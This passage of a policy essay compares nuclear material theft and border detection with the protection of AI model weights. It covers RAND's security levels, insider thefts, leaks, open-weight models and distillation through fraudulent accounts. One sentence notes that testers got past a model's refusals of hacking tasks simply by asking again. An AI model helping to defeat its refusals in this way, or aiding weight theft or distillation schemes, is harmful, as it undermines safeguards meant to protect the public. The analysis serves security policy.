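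The total includes 730 thefts and attempted thefts, about 55% of them during transport. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) explains that most of the missing items were radioactive sources from industrial or medical equipment, which thieves may value as scrap. These sources cannot be used to make a nuclear bomb.

Bomb material appears much less often. The IAEA (2019) counted 12 confirmed cases of trafficking or malicious use involving highly enriched uranium from 1993 to 2018, and two involving plutonium. Most seizures of such material involved grams, and the last to involve kilograms was in 1994, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). These figures depend on what governments choose to report. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal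 programmes for Congress, lists a later Russian seizure of 1.7 kilograms, in 1995.

That list, in GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2002), covers 20 cases between 1992 and 2001 that together involved about 16 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 0.4 kilograms of plutonium. Over half of the uranium was only 20–36% enriched, so the 16 kilograms contained about 9 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly a third of what the IAEA considers enough for a bomb.

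Police investigations uncovered 17 of the 20 cases. Radiation detectors at the Georgian border may have helped in another. A contamination test exposed a worker who had carried plutonium-tainted rags out of a German plant. Customs officers made the remaining seizure, in Bulgaria in 1999, without a radiation detector. An officer thought a driver looked like a smuggler, found a document describing uranium and turned down a bribe. He then searched the car and found four grams of uranium in a lead container.

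GAO describes only one case in which the owners of the material noticed the loss first. In 1993, Russian naval security found fuel rods missing from a storage site in Murmansk and caught the thieves, including a guard at the site, before they left the area.

An engineer at the Luch institute near Moscow stole 1.5 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium over five months in 1992. The plant's accounts allowed for losses of a few per cent in processing, and he kept his thefts within that allowance. Police arrested him on suspicion of stealing equipment and only then discovered the uranium.

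Some thefts may still be undiscovered. US officials think three separate seizures of bomb-grade material came from one Russian plant, Mayak, which produced it in the early 1990s, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2015). Nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn notes that smugglers often describe tiny quantities as samples of a larger stock. They may be lying to attract buyers, but if not, someone has held that stock for decades.

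The buyers in these cases were often police officers, so real demand is hard to judge. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, recounts that Takeshi Ebisawa, an alleged Japanese gangster, pleaded guilty to offering uranium and plutonium to American agents who he thought represented Iran. The IAEA doesn't know how many sales to real buyers have succeeded.

### Guarding plants and watching borders

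From the early 1990s the US Energy Department paid for fences, cameras, alarms and better record-keeping at Russian nuclear sites. The department counted 175 buildings and 62 warhead sites as secured by late 2006, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007). But it counted a building as secured once the building had received limited upgrades, even when the department planned more.

The work was unfinished when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and cooperation almost stopped. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) concluded that the programme had improved security, but that outsiders knew little about conditions since 2014, including whether Russia had maintained the equipment. An auditor on GAO's *Russian Nuclear Material Safety* (2020) podcast passed on a concern that Russian sites were paying too little attention to the risk from insiders.

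It is harder to say whether the upgrades prevented thefts. Ewell, in *NIS Nuclear Smuggling Since 1995*, counted at least seven clear cases of stolen bomb material from the former Soviet Union between 1992 and 1994, followed by a lull. The lull began at about the time the United States expanded its programme in 1995, but most buildings were upgraded later, so the programme can't explain much of the initial fall. Potter and Sokova (2002) counted ten cases up to mid-1995 and warned that the data on trafficking were unreliable. Critics also accused German police of creating a market by buying plutonium undercover in Munich in 1994, and fewer stings would mean fewer cases.

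Removing the material gives clearer results. Between April 2009 and December 2013, the Energy Department exceeded its targets for removing and disposing of highly enriched uranium and plutonium around the world, at a cost of more than $600 million, according to ExchangeMonitor (2015), a trade newsletter. It missed its targets for upgrading security and for converting reactors to safer fuel. More than 30 countries now have no highly enriched uranium, so none can be stolen there, however poor the security is.

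The border programme had a poor start. By 2001, six American agencies had spent $86 million helping about 30 countries stop nuclear smuggling, but GAO's auditors found equipment that nobody was using. One country never installed about half of its detectors. Lithuania's detectors sat in the basement of the American embassy for two years during an argument over a $12,600 power line. At one crossing, guards switched the detectors off in exchange for a bottle of alcohol.

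Even a working detector has trouble with highly enriched uranium, which is only weakly radioactive and easy to shield with lead. A border official told the auditors that a dedicated smuggler had a 90% chance of getting through his country's controls. If he is right, the controls would stop one smuggling trip in ten, while a plant that halved its thefts would prevent half of the trips.

The United States installed most of the detectors after GAO's 20 cases, so it would be unfair to judge them on those cases alone. In 2003 Georgian guards arrested a man carrying about 170 grams of highly enriched uranium at the Armenian border. In 2010, though, two men took a train across the same border with 18 grams in a lead-lined cigarette box, and police caught them only because their buyer was an undercover officer.

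The programme eventually worked with 59 countries, by GAO's count. According to ExchangeMonitor's *GAO* (2016), auditors found that it still couldn't adequately measure its progress. Its separate seaport project had cost $850 million, and GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* urged officials to take unused detectors out of storage. Detectors may also deter smugglers from trying to cross, but nobody has measured that effect.

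The evidence therefore favours source security, and removal in particular, more because border detection found so little than because auditors proved that upgrades stopped thefts. However, GAO's *Overseas Nuclear Material Security* (2023) reported that some countries still guarded their nuclear sites inadequately and that poor relations kept American officials from helping some of those countries.

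### RAND's five security levels

Weights don't pass through customs, so the closest equivalent to a radiation detector is software that watches how much data leaves the developer's network.

Assessments of a developer's defences usually start with *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The study lists 38 ways to steal weights and assesses how feasible each would be for attackers of different strengths. The methods include stealing passwords, exploiting software flaws, tampering with equipment before delivery, entering buildings, and recruiting or threatening staff.

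The study then defined five security levels (SLs) by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | One skilled professional | Several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten experts, several months and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | State hacking agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
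| SL5 | Top state hacking agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. For the nearer term, it advised keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely watched systems and reducing the number of people who can access them, an approach similar to the removal of nuclear material.

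### What developers say about their own security

In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tightened security for its model weights. It described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

The second measure limits how much data can leave the servers, and it relies on the large size of the weight file. A billion words of a chatbot's answers take up about 6 gigabytes, while the largest Llama 3.1 model takes up 810 gigabytes. If a thief could slip out 10 gigabytes a day without exceeding the limit, copying that model would take 81 days. The Luch engineer also stole a little at a time, but his plant's accounting allowed for small losses and nobody was looking for a pattern.

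Anthropic said these protections were meant to stop most criminal groups and insiders. They did not cover attacks by states with major hacking programmes, and a change to Anthropic's policy that month also excluded sophisticated insiders who already had access to the systems that handle weights. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's conclusion about SL5 as one reason a single company could not promise the highest levels of protection.

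Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended security around SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological weapons, and around SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations did not describe security DeepMind had already achieved. DeepMind added that one developer's security does much less good if others don't match it. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI wrote that its security was enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had started keeping some technology on offline computers, scanning staff fingerprints and blocking outgoing connections by default.

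Taken at face value, the Anthropic and xAI statements describe something near SL3. But the companies were describing their own security, and outsiders have had little opportunity to test the claims. Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, concluded in April 2025 that every American AI data centre was vulnerable to Chinese espionage, and warned that those under construction might be impossible to fix once built. That conclusion is based largely on interviews, so it is expert opinion rather than a test result.

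Public knowledge of past break-ins is also incomplete. In early 2023 a hacker got into a forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their technology, though not the systems that held its models. The company told its staff, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from the New York Times.

### Thieves with a staff badge

The best-documented thefts from technology companies involve insiders. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres between May 2022 and April 2023. He pasted the text into a note-taking program on his work laptop, saved it as PDF files and uploaded more than a thousand of them to a personal account. By then he was also dealing with Chinese start-ups, and he later founded his own.

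In December 2023 Google noticed that Ding had uploaded more files from China. He told an investigator that he only wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google found the earlier uploads weeks later, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. Meanwhile, another employee had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door to make him appear to be at work. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

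Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the United States and allied governments. From 2022 to 2025 he copied at least eight components onto a portable drive and sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertises to the Russian government. The broker promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and he received about $1.3 million. He also oversaw the company's investigation of a leak. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 and received a sentence of seven years and three months in February 2026.

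Neither man took model weights. But like weights, the tools Williams stole were files that a government badly wanted, and L3Harris still had its own copies after the theft. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million, about 27 times what Williams received. A thief may accept far less than the goods are worth, so a developer can't assume that only a huge bribe would tempt its staff.

Requiring two people to approve access is a response to thefts like these. If 100 employees can reach the weights and one person in a thousand would steal them, the chance that at least one of the 100 is a thief is 9.5%. The chance that there are two or more is under 0.5%, and they would have to find each other without alerting anyone. The rule helps less if one person can trick a colleague into approving a request, or if the thief is the person who enforces the rule. Williams, for example, oversaw his company's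 inquiry into thefts he had committed himself.

In April 2026, a small group of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. According to Bloomberg, they got in through an outside contractor's systems. They could send the model questions and read its answers, but Anthropic still held the weights and could close the access. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the intrusion had spread beyond the contractor's systems. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the security of the weights, but it shows that a company's access restrictions can fail through its partners.

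### The arithmetic of copies

A developer that serves a model from several data centres needs the weights in each of them. Suppose that each site has a 2% chance of a successful theft every year, and that thefts at different sites are independent. The chance that at least one site loses a copy is one minus the chance that all of them stay safe:

risk = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^number of sites

| Sites | Risk in one year | Risk over three years |
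|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 26% |
| 20 | 33% | 70% |

To hold the total risk at 2% a year with 20 sites, the developer would have to cut the risk at each one to 0.1%. The 2% is invented, and real sites differ. One bad site can add more risk than many good ones. If 19 sites each have a 2% risk and the last has 20%, the total is about 45%.

It is also unrealistic to treat the sites' risks as independent, because the sites run the same software and answer to the same administrators. If the only way into any site were a flaw shared by all 20, the total risk would be 2%, the same as for a single site. The real total for 20 sites with a 2% risk each lies somewhere between 2% and 33%. Sites run by different companies with separate staff should be nearer the upper end.

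A useful amount of nuclear material is harder to steal than an AI model. A bomb takes many kilograms, so the loss of a few hundred grams from a plant is a warning instead of a catastrophe, whereas a model thief needs only one complete file.

An encrypted copy of the weights is useless without the key. A developer can encrypt the weights whenever it stores or sends them, so the IAEA's finding that most thefts happen in transport doesn't apply to them. The weights have to be decrypted to run, but newer AI chips can do this inside the chip, so that even the data centre's staff don't see them. This is called confidential computing. The main remaining risks are flaws in the chip and theft of the keys. The keys take up only a few bytes and are easier to guard than 20 buildings, but anyone who stole them could unlock every copy.

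The simplest protection is to keep the weights at fewer sites, but no single site has enough chips and electricity to serve hundreds of millions of users. Some customers also want their data to stay in their own country, and a developer with one site goes offline whenever that site does. Distance is a smaller problem, because a signal takes about 160 milliseconds to travel by fibre from Sydney to Virginia and back, which adds little to a wait of several seconds for an answer. Anthropic sells access to its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so it gains customers but has to rely on more companies' staff and networks.

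A developer can reduce the conflict by serving ordinary models everywhere and keeping the most dangerous one at a few sites for a limited number of customers. Serving fewer customers takes fewer chips, so a restricted release such as Mythos Preview's also makes it easier to keep the number of copies small. But fewer people then benefit from the best model, and the developer earns less from it while it is new.

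### Can a company withstand a determined state?

Intelligence agencies have a discouraging record of protecting their own secrets. In 2017 WikiLeaks published a large collection of CIA hacking tools that an employee, Joshua Schulte, had stolen the year before. The agency's internal review found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on portable drives. It concluded that if the thief had given the tools to another state instead of publishing them, "we might still be unaware of the loss". An AI company has less experience of counter-espionage than the CIA, less power to vet its employees and a commercial reason to keep its systems easy to work with.

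The CIA's failures were basic, though, and a careful company could avoid them. Imperfect security also helps. Moving from SL3 to SL4 would stop routine operations by the leading state agencies, and only a few governments could mount anything stronger. Those governments have other targets too, and they can't run an operation that takes 1,000 people several years against all of them.

Governments could help AI developers protect their model weights. They already vet staff, test defences and share warnings at companies that make weapons, and RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* argues that SL5, its highest security level, would need similar support. Developers might resist, because vetting would exclude many of the foreign researchers they depend on, and because a government that guards the weights could more easily take control of them.

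Delaying a break-in helps less than it seems to. If a state needs two years to break in and a model is outdated in one, the model it set out to steal will be outdated by the time it gets in. But an intruder who stays hidden in the network can take the next model as soon as the developer finishes training it.

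## Copying: why leaked information cannot be seized back

When a server is stolen, its owner no longer has it, and only one data centre at a time can use it. Economists call such goods "rival" because one person's possession of them prevents another's. Model weights are non-rival, so after a theft the developer can still run the model, as can the thief and everyone the thief shares the weights with.

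Seizure works on rival goods. If smugglers hold 100 servers and police seize 30, the smugglers have 70 left. If 100 people hold a file and police erase 99 of the copies, the last person can replace all of them the same day. Police therefore have to find every copy:

chance of recovering a file = (chance of erasing any one copy)^(number of copies)

If police have a 95% chance of erasing each copy of a stolen file, they have an 86% chance of erasing every copy when there are three, and a 0.6% chance when there are 100. A developer that catches the thief within hours, before the file has spread, may still get it back.

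Copying can also lower the price of leaked information. Dealers in Shenzhen could ask $3.2 million for a B300 server because they couldn't easily get more. Someone who buys a file can resell it and still have it, so the price falls towards the cost of copying unless the holders keep it to themselves. Sellers can get around this by selling the file together with something nobody can copy. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, thinks A. Q. Khan's network used a bomb design this way, as an incentive to buy its expensive centrifuges.

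### Four leaks

*Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reports that Khan's network sold Libya the design of a Chinese warhead tested in 1966. When Libya gave up its weapons programme, inspectors sealed the documents and officials moved them to Washington. Nobody could rule out that photocopies existed, but recovering the documents was close to an ordinary seizure.

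In 2004 Swiss investigators seized more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted files from the Tinners, the Swiss family that supplied Khan's network, and found designs for smaller and more advanced warheads. The Swiss government later destroyed the files, saying it wanted to keep them from terrorists. But investigators had reportedly found the same design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities (Crail, *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*). A senior IAEA official asked how anyone could recover the designs without knowing who had them.

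The second leak was deliberate. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas nonprofit founded by the law student Cody Wilson, published plans for the Liberator, a 3D-printable plastic pistol. Within two days people had downloaded the plans more than 100,000 times, according to Motherboard. The State Department then told the group to treat the plans as controlled arms data until it decided whether they were. Wilson took them down, but copies remained on Mega, a file-hosting service in New Zealand, and on the file-sharing site Pirate Bay. "I mean, we win," he told Popular Science (2013). Even if officials had a 99.99% chance of erasing each of 100,000 copies, their chance of erasing all of them would have been about one in 22,000.

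Plans for printed guns have not replaced gun factories. In 2021 nearly all the guns that American police traced still came from licensed factories or importers. Anyone can copy the plans, but the printer and the ammunition cost money, and a factory-made pistol is usually better.

The third leak did the most damage. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered to auction hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Bidders offered almost nothing, perhaps because they couldn't inspect the tools before paying. In April 2017 the group published some of the tools for free, including EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing.

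Four weeks later somebody built EternalBlue into WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom and spread by itself. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of the hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. The NSA couldn't take EternalBlue back, but Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack that made the tool useless on computers that had it installed. WannaCry mostly hit computers without the fix.

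The fourth leak was of Meta's first LLaMA models, announced in February 2023. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on an internet forum. The largest version had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. Within days a programmer had released software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. Nobody seems to have traced serious harm to the leak, and in July Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. LLaMA was well behind the best closed models of its day, so its leak is weak evidence of what a leak of today's strongest model would do.

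### The argument that nobody can control weights

Cases like these lead some people to conclude that protecting weights is pointless. Their argument has four premises:

1. Copying the weights costs almost nothing.
2. One leak is enough.
3. Anyone who holds a copy can use it.
4. A copy keeps its value.

If all four are true, security only postpones the day when everybody has the model.

Copying a file takes almost no effort once it is on the open internet. Getting a model's weights out of the developer's network is harder, especially for larger models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 2,800 gigabytes. If a limit on outgoing data held a thief to 10 gigabytes a day, copying it would take 280 days, and a better model would probably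 be on sale by then.

How far a leaked file spreads depends on what the thief does with it. The Shadow Brokers and whoever leaked LLaMA published their copies. A government that steals a model has good reasons to keep it secret, since publishing it would help its rivals and alert the developer. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group linked to China had been using versions of some of the NSA's tools since March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. That group attacked a handful of targets, while WannaCry, which was built on a published tool, spread around the world in a day.

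When a state steals a model's weights, usually only that state gains a copy. This may be very dangerous, but it doesn't give the model to every criminal. The state also has to guard its copy, and the developer can do nothing if a dishonest employee there leaks it again.

### What it takes to run a stolen model

Libya's experience suggests that not everyone with a copy can use it. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Libya bought centrifuge information from Khan around 1990 and later decided that it hadn't been worth the money. It received the warhead documents about a decade after that purchase, but inspectors concluded that it couldn't have designed or made the parts of a weapon, which required engineers and machine tools that the documents didn't supply.

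Using model weights takes less expertise than using a bomb design, because free software will run them, but it does require chips. Kimi K3's 2,800 gigabytes would fit in the memory of two B300 servers, which cost about $1.1 million in the United States and $6.4 million at the November price in Shenzhen. The model would fit in one server if each weight were stored in half a byte, with some loss of quality. Closed developers don't publish the size of their best models, which could be larger.

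Serving many users takes far more servers, and the best public figures come from DeepSeek. In early 2025 it disclosed that its chatbot and its paid service for programmers ran on an average of 227 eight-chip servers, about 1,800 Nvidia H800s, and handled 776 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in one day. Together, the chips had more than twice the computing power that BIS now lets a data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence. DeepSeek's model had 671 billion weights, about a quarter as many as Kimi K3, so a newer model would probably need more chips.

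These figures also allow a rough estimate of what an attacker could do. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, tested models on a simulated attack against a company network, allowing 100 million tokens per attempt. At DeepSeek's rate, one server could make about 34 attempts a day, and making 1,000 a day would take about 30 servers. A criminal gang could rent one server, and export controls are very unlikely to prevent that.

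Chip controls are more effective against larger uses. Suppose a government wanted to run a million AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, each producing 50 tokens a second around the clock. DeepSeek reported that a server could produce about 14,800 tokens a second, so the agents would need about 3,400 servers, or 27,000 chips. A model four times as demanding would need over 100,000 chips, about 4% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use. China could do this, but only by taking the chips from other work.

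Chip controls and weight security support each other, though unevenly. A country short of chips gains a great deal from stealing a model because it no longer needs the chips for training, which are the larger expense at first. Tighter chip controls therefore make weights more tempting to steal, and poor security would undo part of what those controls achieve.

### How fast a model loses its value

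A bomb design keeps its value for decades. Khan sold Libya a 35-year-old design that would have worked as well as it did in 1966. EternalBlue stopped working on each computer once the owner installed Microsoft's fix. A model loses its commercial value when an equally good one is available for free, which has been happening within months.

Open-weight models are models whose weights anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far they trail by finding the day when a closed model on public sale first matched an open model's score on an index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

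Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026, compared with three months in an estimate from October 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 tests and found a longer gap on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the secret tests are probably the better guide.

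| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking ability, two open models of 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking ability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| The same analysis | Tests with secret questions | 8–10 months |

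A thief's lead might be longer than these numbers because they are measured from the day a closed model goes on sale. Developers have stronger unreleased models, and an intruder in a developer's network could steal one.

Ageing also matters less if the danger comes from a fixed ability. A model that can help someone break into a hospital's network doesn't get worse at it when a better model comes out. Defenders can still use the delay, which AISI describes as preparation time in which organisations with access to the best closed models can fix their weaknesses before anyone can run an equally capable model without safeguards. That time is short. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at about $1,000 each. WannaCry also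 exploited a flaw that already had a fix, but its makers needed the NSA's tool to do it.

### Models that nobody has to steal

Criminals have little reason to steal weights if a free model is good enough. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. It attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell access to models through the interface (API) that developers offer to programmers.

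The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, so AI had changed only the speed, scale and cost of attacks. AISI's figures also suggest that AI makes attacks cheaper. Each of its attempts on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open model that didn't get as far. V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's shorter hacking tasks, but the testers got around this by asking again.

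A developer can close a reseller's accounts once it finds them, but it can't do anything about an open model that someone has already downloaded. Deliberately publishing weights therefore has the same effect as a public leak.

A country's ban on publishing model weights would bind only its own companies. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists eight key open-weight models released since June 2025, seven from Chinese companies and one from OpenAI. Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

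Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues for open release mainly on grounds of ownership. It describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little or no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. "None of them asked permission, and none of them could have rented this," writes Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer. Mozilla also fears that a few companies will control access to AI, as one company once tried to control access to the web.

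AISI worries about misuse but accepts much of this. It notes that users of an open model can keep their data on their own machines, that no provider can change or withdraw the model, and that some safety research, including some of AISI's own, is impossible without the weights.

Supporters also argue that open models help defenders. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in a security breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The WannaCry ransomware attack supports this criticism, since many hospitals still hadn't installed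 a free fix two months after its release.

Publishing model weights brings the most benefit for small, specialised models and the most risk for the most capable ones. A model built for cassava farming is of no use to a hacker, so a government could restrict the few models with dangerous abilities and leave the rest alone. It would still need the Chinese government's cooperation, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models.

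### Distillation

A company can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, by training another model on its answers. Developers routinely use this method, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. In March 2023, Stanford researchers had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, trained the smallest LLaMA model on them and got a passable chatbot for less than $600.

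In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still distilling American models. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

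| Company | Exchanges with Claude, as alleged | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, computer use and vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers and replies that avoid censored topics |

Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical data, in some cases to particular researchers. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach, so no single account looked unusual. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A distiller can switch to each new model in this way, while stolen weights become outdated.

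DeepSeek had answered a similar accusation in 2025. In documents published with its *Nature* article, it said that its R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning written by OpenAI's models, but conceded that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers those models had written. Such answers were widespread online by then, so some unintended distillation was hard to avoid.

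Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. American developers trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. Anthropic's complaint is narrower and concerns false accounts and broken terms of service, but a Chinese company has little to fear from an American contract claim.

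How much the three companies gained is also uncertain. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges contain 16 billion tokens, worth about $400,000 at the $25 per million that Anthropic charged for its best model's answers. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly a thousand times as many. The Stanford experiment showed that a small amount of good material can still teach a model a great deal late in its training. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges seem too few to explain much of what its models can do. Anthropic claims that the companies' progress depends significantly on what they extracted, but it competes with them and supports export controls, and the number of exchanges doesn't show whether the claim is true.

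In response, Anthropic has built software that looks for coordinated accounts and repetitive requests, checks the identity of some kinds of customers more strictly, and shares warning signs with other developers and cloud companies. Sharing matters because a distiller can spread its requests over several developers, just as pharmacies once split their opioid orders among distributors. Anthropic is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers, which may be difficult because clear, well-reasoned answers help both customers and distillers.

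Anthropic argues that chip controls also help against distillation, since distilling at scale takes advanced chips. Those chips are needed mainly to build the model that does the learning. A company needs thousands of chips to train a strong base model, but training it further on 16 billion tokens of answers from another company's model takes a small fraction of that.
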